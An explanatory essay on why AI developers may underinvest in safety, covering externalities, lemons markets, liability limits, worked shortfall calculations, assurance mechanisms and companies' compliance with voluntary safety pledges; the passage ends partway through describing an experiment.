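# Market failures in AI development and the trust mechanisms proposed to correct them

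## What makes firms invest in safety, and when markets fail to

AI developers decide, within the law, how much to spend on making their systems safe. The costs include testing, security, safeguards against misuse, and sales lost when they hold back a release. A market failure occurs when firms and buyers, each acting in their own interest, produce a worse result for society than is achievable. Many researchers suspect that this happens with AI safety, and that developers spend less on it than society would want. They are mainly concerned about frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. The proposed remedies include disclosure rules, certification, outside audits, liability and insurance, and government-approved private verifiers. Most of these remedies have precedents in older industries, as does the economic theory behind them.

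### Three sources of safety in the car industry

Three pressures ordinarily push a firm to make its products safer. Buyers prefer safe products and stop buying from sellers with bad reputations. Courts can order a firm to pay for injuries its products cause. Regulators set minimum standards.

*The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes how market forces, regulation and liability push firms toward safety in several industries, including cars. Audi's annual US sales fell from 74,000 in 1985 to about 23,000 in 1988 after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A US study later attributed the problem to the drivers, so buyers may have punished a defect that did not exist. Volvo, whose cars did well in crash tests, could charge a premium. Federal rules cover seat belts, fuel tanks, windshields and tyres, and one analysis of crash data from 1975 to 1978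 estimated that new rules had saved as many as 9,200 lives. Carmakers must also pay for an injury if they could have used a safer design at reasonable cost.

Scholars dispute how much the threat of liability adds to safety. John Graham, whose work Polinsky and Shavell review, found no detectable effect of liability on American road deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also studied five hazards, including the Ford Pinto's exploding fuel tank, and found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to worries about their reputation. Lawsuits may have hastened some improvements, but none depended on them. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that liability towards customers is often not worth its cost for widely sold products, since the two sides spend more than a dollar on legal expenses for every dollar that reaches a victim. *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (Goldberg and Zipursky,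 2010) replies directly to them and defends such liability. National death rates cannot settle the dispute, because a small effect would not show up in them. The sceptical conclusion also depends on buyers and regulators already doing so much for car safety that liability adds little, a condition that matters for AI.

Reputation gives firms a reason to prevent only the harm that buyers notice. Polinsky and Shavell expect market pressure to be weak when losses are small or rare, hard to trace to a product, slow to appear, or concealed.

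### How much safety is enough

Safety spending is socially optimal when the next dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $25 chainsaw guard that is worth fitting because it prevents $100 of accident losses. To extend their example, suppose the saw causes $200 of expected harm with no guard, a second $25 device prevents another $40, and a third prevents another $15. Spending plus remaining harm totals $200 with no device, $125 with one, $110 with two and $120 with three. Two devices are best for society, although $60 of expected harm remains. In symbols, if *x* is spending on safety and *H*(*x*) is the expected harm that remains, the optimum minimises *x* + *H*(*x*), which happens where *H*′(*x*) = −1.

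The optimal level of risk is above zero, and a firm can spend too much on safety. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* argues that safer products cost more, and that buyers lose if they value the added safety at less than the rise in price.

A well-informed buyer would pay for the first two devices, so the manufacturer would fit them without any law. This happens only if buyers know what the devices do and would themselves suffer the harm that the devices prevent.

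### Where the market goes wrong

An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a pizza parlour, which loses customers if its food poisons people but probably not if its vans hit pedestrians. Exxon's revenue, for example, rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Because customers may not punish a firm for harming strangers, even these two sceptics of liability think the case for it is stronger when the victims are strangers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an AI example: when a system enables someone to create intimate images of a person without consent, the victim bears a cost that the system's price does not include.

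*Information asymmetry* means that one side of a deal knows something relevant that the other side cannot observe. In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described how this affects the used car market. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad will not pay extra for good ones, so owners of good cars stop selling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. A company that deals with another firm's agent cannot see whether that firm governs the agent well, so firms earn less from good governance than they should.

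*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) notes that AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up sales. A customer with such a promise has less reason to check what the system produces.

A *public good* is something that everyone can use once it exists, and that one person's use does not diminish. A published method for testing models for dangerous abilities is an example. Rivals can use it without paying, so each developer has reason to leave the work to others. Safety training of a model that many companies build on is similar in some respects. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that chooses how much safety training to do and then bargains over fees with several competing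 firms, each of which can add training of its own. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. Even if harm to third parties is ignored, the provider may invest too little, because its fees return only part of the gain its work creates. The model covers errors such as toxic output or unqualified advice, but not catastrophes.

In a *collective action problem*, all parties would gain if they all held back, but each has reason not to because of what it expects the others to do. For example, any developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Such problems are not always bad for the public. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a price war is also a collective action problem, and it benefits buyers.

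### Why the same pressures may be weaker for AI

Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, argue that buyers, courts and regulators give AI companies the same kinds of incentives to invest in safety that they give other firms, but weaker ones.

Markets can fail to make firms invest in safety because buyers cannot inspect a complex machine learning model, just as airline passengers cannot inspect flight software. Buyers could wait and learn from accidents, but that exposes everyone to the first accident, and some accidents may be irreversible. Developers and regulators have the same problem to a lesser degree, since neural networks are hard to interpret and nobody can test every input. A developer that is overconfident in its system will underinvest in safety without meaning to.

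AI can also harm people outside the transaction. For example, bias in the software courts use for pretrial assessments harms defendants, who did not buy it. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are so diffuse that a court could hardly attribute them to one company. A very large harm could exceed what any company or insurer can pay, and a firm that can lose no more than its assets has reason to give too little weight to the worst outcomes.

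Regulation could push firms to invest in safety where markets don't, but it requires technical knowledge that governments may lack, moves slowly, and may drive companies to another country. If AI progress came in sudden leaps, a developer could gain a decisive lead before customers or courts had time to react.

Competition further weakens firms' already weak incentives to invest in safety. When speed is worth more, money spent on safety has a higher opportunity cost, and if one company cuts its safety spending, the others have a reason to do the same. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make those companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause. They also name five factors that make cooperation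 between developers more likely, including trust.

Companies consist of people who care what their products do, and motives other than profit mostly favour caution. Askell and colleagues assume that companies seek only profit in order to examine a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also concede that being first may bring little advantage, because later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Some business scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first, which would make a race to cut safety less likely. The paper is therefore not a forecast but an analysis of pessimistic scenarios in which the leader has at least a moderate advantage.

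Its account of regulation is out of date. In 2019 hardly any law dealt specifically with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that the European Union's AI Act has since entered into force and that California and South Korea have passed their own laws, though it is too early to say how these affect actual risk. The older doubts about liability persist. Victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users.

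Like cars, popular chatbots are widely sold, and their visible failures attract press coverage. But if buyers are poorly informed, regulation is new and many victims are not customers, then Polinsky and Shavell's reasons for doing without liability mostly do not apply.

### Ways to give outsiders confidence

Assurance is any process that gives outsiders justified confidence in a claim about a system or company. Writers on AI use the terms for its different forms loosely, but the differences matter to anyone who has to rely on assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives working definitions of evaluation and audit, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives one of accreditation.

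| Form | What happens | Who chiefly relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A developer publishes information about its system or practices | Users, researchers, regulators, rival developers |
| Evaluation | Someone measures or analyses a property of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it | The developer itself, business customers, regulators |
| Audit | An outside party with access to non-public information checks claims or compliance and reports a conclusion | Business customers, investors, insurers, regulators |
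| Certification | An authorised body states that a product, process or organisation meets a written standard | Purchasing departments, users without expertise |
| Accreditation | A recognised authority confirms that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial | Everyone who relies on the certifier or auditor |

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI, shows how certification and accreditation fit together. A company that meets the standard can obtain a certificate from a certification body. UKAS, the British national accreditation service, is developing a scheme to accredit these bodies. The certificate covers the company's management procedures and does not prove that a given model is safe.

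Rival developers also have a stake in audits. Brundage and colleagues argue that wide participation discourages companies from cutting corners to gain a short-term lead, but that if only some companies take part, the careful ones bear the cost.

Demand for AI assurance seems to be growing. techUK's June 2026 statement, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (DSIT is the British technology ministry), describes investors who require assurance evidence before investing, insurers who weigh it in coverage decisions, and purchasing teams who are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK is a trade association with a role in building the assurance market, so it has an interest in reporting that demand is growing.

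Tomei and colleagues use a formula to explain why such parties would pay for information. They value an AI investment as *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*), the expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, where *σ* measures the spread of possible returns and *λ* the investor's dislike of risk. For an investor with a *λ* of 0.5, an investment with an expected return of $10 million and a spread of $6 million is worth $7 million. If an audit narrows the spread to $2 million, the value rises to $9 million, so a developer with a good audit can charge more or borrow more cheaply.

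But *E*(*X*) is a private return, and harm to third parties enters neither term unless something makes the company pay for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the same distinction, treating audits and certificates as useful signals because they are costly to fake. Where externalities are large and outsiders can see little, however, disclosure alone cannot restore the incentive to invest in safety, so liability has to.

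### The case for caution about regulation

Markets under-reward innovation too. An inventor pays the full cost of a breakthrough, while competitors copy it and later inventors build on it. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) argue that heavy regulation can therefore worsen an existing shortage of research. Strict liability has a similar effect, because a firm bears the losses from an experiment but collects only part of the gains. But they expect firms with no liability at all to race to market regardless of danger, so they still see a role for government.

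Their main historical example is nuclear power. In the 1950s engineers were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules came to favour the same designs. Light-water reactors took over the world market, although experts at the time did not consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety. Regulators could repeat the mistake with AI. A cap on model size, for instance, might block the larger models that some evidence suggests are easier to align with users' intentions.

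Bryan and Teodoridis also observe that the first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, ran to over 100 pages without mentioning large language models. This example is weaker than it looks, because legislators did add rules for general-purpose models, though late, before the Act entered into force in 2024. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard raises investment in safety, but a strict one cuts profits and could slow adoption or push the provider out of the market.

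Bryan and Teodoridis advise regulators to name the exact market failure they want to correct, to prefer liability after harm occurs, and to restrict AI in advance only for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. Askell and colleagues would object that liability works only if the company can still pay and a court can still enforce the judgment. The two positions overlap, since Bryan and Teodoridis also cite theoretical work that favours keeping AI out of high-risk sectors, such as nuclear plants, when harm may be irreversible. How far a government should rely on liability then depends on how much of the expected harm comes from accidents too large for any developer to pay for.

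## Estimating how much safety a developer will leave unpaid for

A developer that bears only part of the harm from an accident has reason to pay for only part of the prevention. Applying the spending rule from the chainsaw example to the chance of a single large accident gives a rough estimate of the shortfall. Shavell (1986) used a model of this kind in *The Judgment Proof Problem*.

Let *s* be the developer's spending on safety and *H* the total harm if the accident happens. The probability of an accident is *p*₀ if the developer spends nothing and falls to *p*₀·exp(−*s*/*k*) if it spends *s*, so expected harm is *H*·*p*₀·exp(−*s*/*k*). The constant *k* measures how expensive safety is. Each additional *k* dollars removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so returns diminish as the risk shrinks.

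Society's total cost is *s* + *p*₀·exp(−*s*/*k*)·*H*, which is lowest when *s* = *k*·ln(*p*₀*H*/*k*). A developer that bears a share *a* of the harm minimises the same sum with *aH* in place of *H*, so it spends *k*·ln(*a*·*p*₀*H*/*k*), which is *k*·ln(1/*a*) less than the amount that minimises society's cost.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that *k* is $50 million, *p*₀ is 1%, *H* is $100 billion and *a* is 10%. With no safety spending, expected harm is $1 billion. The best level of spending for society is $50 million × ln 20, or about $150 million, which cuts the probability of an accident to 0.05%. The developer stands to lose only a tenth as much, so it spends $50 million × ln 2, or about $35 million, which leaves the probability at 0.5%. Compared with the best level for society, the developer saves about $115 million and adds $450 million to expected harm.

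A low *a* can also lead a developer to release a system it should have abandoned. Even at the best level of safety, this system costs society $200 million in spending and expected harm. The developer's own cost is only $85 million. If the system brought in $120 million and nobody else gained from it, the developer would release it and society would lose.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

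| Change to the example | Best spending for society | Developer's spending | Risk at society's optimum | Risk the developer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150m | $35m | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| *a* = 50% | $150m | $115m | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| *a* = 5% | $150m | $0 | 0.05% | 1% |
| *p*₀ = 10% | $265m | $150m | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| *p*₀ = 0.1% | $35m | $0 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| *k* = $100m | $230m | $0 | 0.1% | 1% |
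| *H* = $1 trillion, *a* still 10% | $265m | $150m | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| *H* = $1 trillion, *a* falls to 1% | $265m | $35m | 0.005% | 0.5% |

Nobody can measure *p*₀, *H* or *k* well for an accident that has never happened. Errors in *p*₀ and *H* matter less than errors in *k*, because neither appears in the formula for the gap. As long as the developer spends something, it leaves 1/*a* times the optimal risk, whatever the other inputs are. The dollar size of the gap depends on *k*, which may be the hardest of the three to estimate, since it requires knowing how much a given safety budget reduces the risk. The formula stops working once *a*·*p*₀*H* falls below *k*, because the developer then spends nothing and the shortfall is the entire optimal amount.

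The calculation assumes that the curve is smooth, but if a safety method works only above some minimum scale, a small budget may achieve nothing. The calculation also leaves out safety work that pays for itself, for example by making a model reliable enough for customers to want it.

### Why the developer's share is small

Several causes can reduce *a*, and their effects multiply. If half the harm from an accident falls on people who can sue, courts trace half of that to the developer, and the developer can pay 40% of what it owes, then *a* is 10%.

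Harm to third parties reduces *a* because it doesn't lower what customers will pay. Askell and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, which governments can use to suppress political speech. A company might prefer to build in safeguards, but without liability or regulation it may not recover their cost. Microsoft called for regulation of facial recognition in 2018. Harm that courts cannot trace to one company also lowers *a*. People not yet born cannot sue a developer or stop buying from it, so the developer has little financial reason to avoid harming them.

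Harm may also exceed what the developer owns. Shavell called this the *judgment proof problem*, because a firm cannot pay a judgment larger than its assets. A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and then spend too little on running it safely.

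For such a firm, *a* is at most its assets divided by the harm. A developer with $10 billion would bear 10% of a $100 billion accident but only 1% of a $1 trillion accident. As the last row of the table shows, the larger accident raises the best level of spending to $265 million but leaves the developer's spending at $35 million.

The problem is less severe if firms are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take proper care. Proper care then removes a firm's liability altogether, whereas under strict liability a firm pays for every accident it causes, so more care only makes payment less likely. Suppose courts defined proper care in the example as spending $150 million. A developer that would otherwise bear at least 37% of the harm would find it cheaper to comply, but one that would bear 10% would not, because negligence would cost it only $85 million in spending and expected damages.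 Courts would also have to work out what proper care is, which is difficult for a new technology.

Firms with too few assets to cover the harm they might cause also have less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have to pay. Shavell (2005) later analysed minimum-asset requirements and compulsory insurance as possible remedies.

### Would a disaster ruin the developer too?

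Askell and colleagues note that a company will not treat a disaster as someone else's problem if it also hurts the company or its customers, though the company could still give the disaster too little weight. They therefore accept part of the objection that a developer already has every reason to prevent a catastrophe because one would destroy its own business.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, whether to courts, departing customers or the disaster itself. If the developer in the example is worth $10 billion, an *a* of 10% already represents its complete ruin. The objection is much stronger for a company worth $500 billion. If a $100 billion accident were certain to destroy that company, it would spend about $230 million on safety, which is more than the optimum if its customers could move to a rival. But large accidents do not always ruin the companies responsible. Exxon's revenue,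 for example, rose after its oil spill. If the company paid no damages and had only a 2% chance of ruin, its expected loss would be $10 billion, and *a* would again be 10%.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is harmed by its own AI system. The system harms the developer as much as it harms each of *N* households. Society should count all *N* + 1 shares of the harm, but the developer counts only its own, so it releases some systems that do more harm than good.

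Fear of ruin also motivates safety spending only if the developer believes that ruin is possible. In the shortfall formula, a developer that thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is behaves as if *a* were a tenth of its true value, so it could underspend even if an accident would ruin it.

### Promises without penalties

A developer could promise to spend the full $150 million anyway. In the example, keeping this promise would raise its own expected costs from $85 million to $155 million. A developer that cared only about profit would break the promise unless it expected to lose more than $70 million from the resulting fines, lost customers or departing staff. Weak accountability is therefore a failure in its own right, because it prevents a company from making a promise that others have reason to believe, even when both sides would gain from one.

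Formal penalties are small by this standard. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined at most $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

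People inside the company could enforce its promises instead, if they had the power. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, examined twelve companies' frameworks for evidence that they do. Eight companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audit. Nine scored 10% or less for board oversight of risk, though OpenAI's framework allows its board to reverse management's decisions and Naver's gives its board or risk committee the final say. OpenAI's executives can act without the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release against executives' wishes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

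Shareholders also have little financial reason to prevent harm beyond the company's value, because they can lose only what they invested. Even if outside investors object, they cannot replace the board when founders hold most of the votes.

### Whether companies kept their 2023 and 2024 pledges

In 2023 fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every item, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their coauthors.

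The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper elsewhere gives 22.9%, which does not fit the company scores it reports.)

A company could score low without breaking its promise, because the researchers gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies can have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some high scores are also weak evidence of compliance. The average for watermarking and similar labels was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledges, so the scores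 cannot show whether the pledges changed anything. The study's criticism that the White House created no mechanism to monitor compliance is better supported.

Developers have since given outsiders less help in checking. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* records that the share of companies agreeing to submit transparency reports when its researchers contacted them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

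The pledges made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 are easier to check, because the sixteen companies that made them promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Just after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F and its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

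Four more companies signed later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by November 2025. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, lists related documents from two of the eight in its *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI on its devices. The Future of Life Institute found that Zhipu (now Z.ai), one of the Chinese signatories, still had no framework in June 2026.

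The twelve companies that did publish frameworks promised less than the Seoul wording suggests. Stelling and colleagues graded the documents on 65 weighted criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure written commitments rather than conduct. Most companies described a procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, which suggests most could promise far more than they do. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its word.

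Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached specified danger thresholds, according to a review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for action against catastrophic AI risk. Some of them cited what competitors might do as a reason. For the review, seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports overall grades of C+ for Anthropic and C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and failing grades for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

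The grades depend heavily on who awards them. Axios notes that the panel includes several prominent people with serious concerns about advanced AI. Mistral objects that the institute's approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The change in the pause pledges is better evidence, because anyone can compare the old documents with the new ones. A company may have good reasons to revise a pledge, but Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when the company doesn't record and justify its changes.

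### Why a tax on harm may not close the gap

If a developer bears too little of the harm it causes, a government could charge it for the rest through a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity imposes on others. In the example, a $90 billion charge after an accident would in theory raise *a* to 100%. But a developer with $10 billion could not pay it, so the judgment proof problem weakens this kind of tax as much as it weakens lawsuits.

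Charging for all the harm can also delay useful products, because developers do not collect all the benefits. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) first models a single firm that decides when to release a system that may be unsafe. The firm's incentives match society's only if the ratio of the harm it does not pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of its customers' net gain to its profit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm, and full liability would make it too reluctant to release. This result concerns the timing of release, so the best *a* is still 100% for safeguards that cause no delay and do not affect the decision to release.

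Guerreiro and colleagues identify a further problem that arises even if the developer can pay. In their model, a developer can sell a system to a limited test group to learn about its risks before deciding whether to release it to everyone. A tax on the harm that actually occurs produces the best outcome if the developer and the rest of society hold the same beliefs about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic, it expects a smaller tax bill than society would, and releases systems that society would hold back. Optimism has the same effect in the shortfall formula, where a developer that must pay for all the harm, but believes that *p*₀ is 0.1% when it is really 1%, still spends only $35 million.

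A regulator could instead set the tax in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. The developer's optimism then no longer lowers the bill, and in the model such a tax can produce the right decision about full release, but not the right amount of testing. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to profitable sales, so it values the test too highly and exposes too many people to the system. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, but the developer could reduce its tax by claiming to be more pessimistic than it is.

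Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour direct control in two stages. The regulator first approves the system or limits how many people can test it. After a test, the regulator permits full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. In the model, this achieves the best possible outcome without anyone having to know the developer's beliefs. Britain's financial regulator has run a similar scheme since 2015, in which firms test new products on limited groups of customers.

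The result depends on two generous assumptions. The model treats the regulator's view of the risk as society's, but a regulator that is too fearful or too relaxed would impose its error on everyone. It also assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm, but withdrawal cannot undo an irreversible accident during the test or stop harm from an AI model that people have already downloaded.

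## Finding out whether buyers can tell safe AI from unsafe AI

A developer that bears only part of the harm from an accident will spend too little on safety even if its customers know how safe its systems are. If customers do not know, the developer may also lose money on safety that they would otherwise pay for.

### How unsafe systems can drive out safe ones

The used car problem that Akerlof described in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), where "lemons" are bad cars, can also arise with AI systems. Suppose that half of all systems are safe, and that buyers compete, so the price rises to whatever they think a system is worth. Buyers value a safe system at 100 and an unsafe one at 40. A safe system costs 80 to supply and an unsafe one costs 30.

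If buyers can tell the systems apart, safe ones sell for 100 and unsafe ones for 40. Each safe sale creates a gain of 20, and each unsafe sale a gain of 10.

Suppose half of AI systems are safe, and buyers value a safe system at 100 and an unsafe one at 40. If buyers cannot tell them apart, they will pay only the average value, 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, for any system. A safe system costs 80 to make, so its makers would lose 10 on each sale at that price and leave the market. Buyers realise that only unsafe systems remain and lower their offer to 40, which still gives the makers of unsafe systems a profit of 10. No safe systems are sold, although buyers would have paid 100 for one they could recognise. Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose.

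The outcome depends on *q*, the share of systems that are safe. Buyers will pay 40 + 60*q*, which covers the cost of a safe system only if *q* is at least two-thirds. When three-quarters of systems are safe, the price is 85 and both kinds sell. But this market won't last if developers can choose which kind to make. A developer that switches from safe to unsafe systems saves 50 on each sale and still receives 85. As more developers switch, the safe share falls below two-thirds and the remaining developers of safe systems leave the market. As Akerlof puts it, the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller has reason to offer poor quality.

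A market with many grades of quality can vanish. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of paintings that are worth anything from zero to $100,000 to their owners, and 50% more to buyers. Buyers cannot judge a painting's value. At a price of $60,000, only owners who value their paintings at less than $60,000 will sell. Those paintings are worth $30,000 on average to their owners and $45,000 to buyers, so nobody will pay $60,000. The same thing happens at any other price, because the paintings on offer are worth, on average, only three-quarters of the price to buyers. As a result, nothing sells, even though buyers value every painting more than its owner does.

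### Hidden quality and hidden action

Akerlof's model is about *hidden quality*, a property of the product that only the seller knows, such as whether an AI model will help someone build a weapon. Buyers can also face *hidden action*, which is conduct they cannot observe, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described or protected the AI model's weights from theft. Outsiders with access to an AI model can test it for dangerous abilities, but testing it will not show how well the developer protects its weights.

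A common answer to hidden action is to tie payment to results. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that pay should rise with results when better results are evidence of greater effort. But the absence of a rare accident is very weak evidence of effort. In the earlier example, a developer that spends $150 million on safety has a 0.05% chance of an accident, and one that spends $35 million has a 0.5% chance. If a buyer starts out thinking the two amounts are equally likely and no accident happens, the buyer should raise the probability that the developer spent the larger amount from 50% to only about 50.1%.

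Safety is therefore often a *credence good*, a product whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Car repairs are an example, since a driver may never learn whether the old part needed replacing. Users notice some AI failures, such as insults or obviously wrong answers, but they are unlikely to notice that a model would give a stranger dangerous instructions, or that its advice is wrong in a way that will matter only years later. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) cites experimental evidence that people struggle to judge even the accuracy of an algorithm's predictions, both before and after use, and that explanations can make this worse.

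Brand names, one of the remedies that Akerlof lists, help because disappointed customers can stop buying from the company. They help less when customers never learn that a system was unsafe, because those customers have no reason to stop buying.

### When the developer does not know either

Developers and regulators may also be unable to measure a system's risk, as Askell and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Suppose developers in the example cannot tell which of their systems are safe, and that supplying a system costs 55 on average. Buyers pay 70, so every developer expects a profit and stays in the market. Half of the systems sold are unsafe, and a law requiring developers to disclose everything they know would not reveal which ones.

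When neither developers nor buyers know how risky an AI system is, the remedy is research into how to measure risk. Developers may do too little of this research because published methods are a public good. Askell and colleagues expect that companies, regulators or both will have to invest more in measuring risk. Until they do, a regulator may be too strict with some systems and too lenient with others.

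### Why safe developers might reveal themselves

Developers that know their systems are safe have a reason to prove it. In theory, this forces all the others to reveal what they know. Suppose owners of the paintings in Autor's example can get a free and reliable appraisal. The paintings are worth up to $150,000 to buyers, and $75,000 on average. Owners of paintings worth more than $75,000 will get an appraisal. Buyers can then infer that paintings without one are worth less than $75,000, and $37,500 on average. That gives owners of paintings worth more than $37,500 a reason to get an appraisal as well. This process, called *unravelling*, continues until only the owner of a worthless painting has no reason to get an appraisal.

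In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) showed that unravelling can work even with a single seller. In his example, a monopolist sells boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and its labels may be vague but not false. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They should assume that a box with no label is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the exact number. Milgrom reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them.

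If AI markets worked this way, buyers could infer from a developer's silence that its system was unsafe, and governments would only need to punish lies. But most of the AI companies that Stanford's researchers contacted in 2025 did not agree to submit transparency reports. Incomplete disclosure is common enough in other markets that the review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the failure of unravelling as one of its three main theoretical issues.

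One cause is the cost of proof. If an appraisal costs $5,000, only owners who value their paintings at $10,000 or more will pay for one, and the other paintings will not sell. In the AI example, a safe developer earns at most 20 on a sale, so it will leave the market if proof costs more than that. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that costly certification can leave society worse off, because it lowers the average quality of uncertified goods and can push some good producers out. Grossman warned that his result does not hold when disclosure is costly, and urged "extreme caution" about drawing policy conclusions from it.

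Unravelling also fails if buyers cannot check the seller's claims. In Grossman's example, patients can check a doctor's claim about which medical school he attended, but not his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A developer's claim that its model is "safe" is closer to the second. Milgrom's result also requires buyers to know when a seller is withholding something. Buyers may be unable to distinguish a developer that ran 50 tests and published the ten best results from one that ran only ten. Grossman accepts that a disclosure law may be useful when buyers do not know what to ask, which is probably true of many AI buyers.

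*Certification Design with Common Values* describes the economist Ronald Dye's 1985 finding that when some sellers don't know the quality of their goods, sellers of bad goods can stay silent and pass as uninformed. In the same way, an AI developer that found a dangerous ability and said nothing would look just like one that never tested for it.

Finally, unravelling depends on buyers paying attention and treating silence as bad news. Milgrom shows that if buyers can absorb only a few facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many of the uninformed players were not suspicious enough of silence, at least without repeated feedback.

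Buyers who distrust sellers for not disclosing their quality can still be wrong. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, examines Maricopa County, Arizona, where restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grades. Only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online. Among A-grade restaurants, the best were less likely to disclose their grades than the weaker ones, perhaps because they expected customers to take nondisclosure as a sign of confidence.

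### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how 330 people recruited online choose among AI systems when some are lemons. Each participant made 30 yes-or-no decisions, ten in each of three tasks: spotting skin cancer in images, approving loans and detecting fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether the answer was right. A fresh pool of ten systems then appeared, so nobody could stay with a system that had done well.

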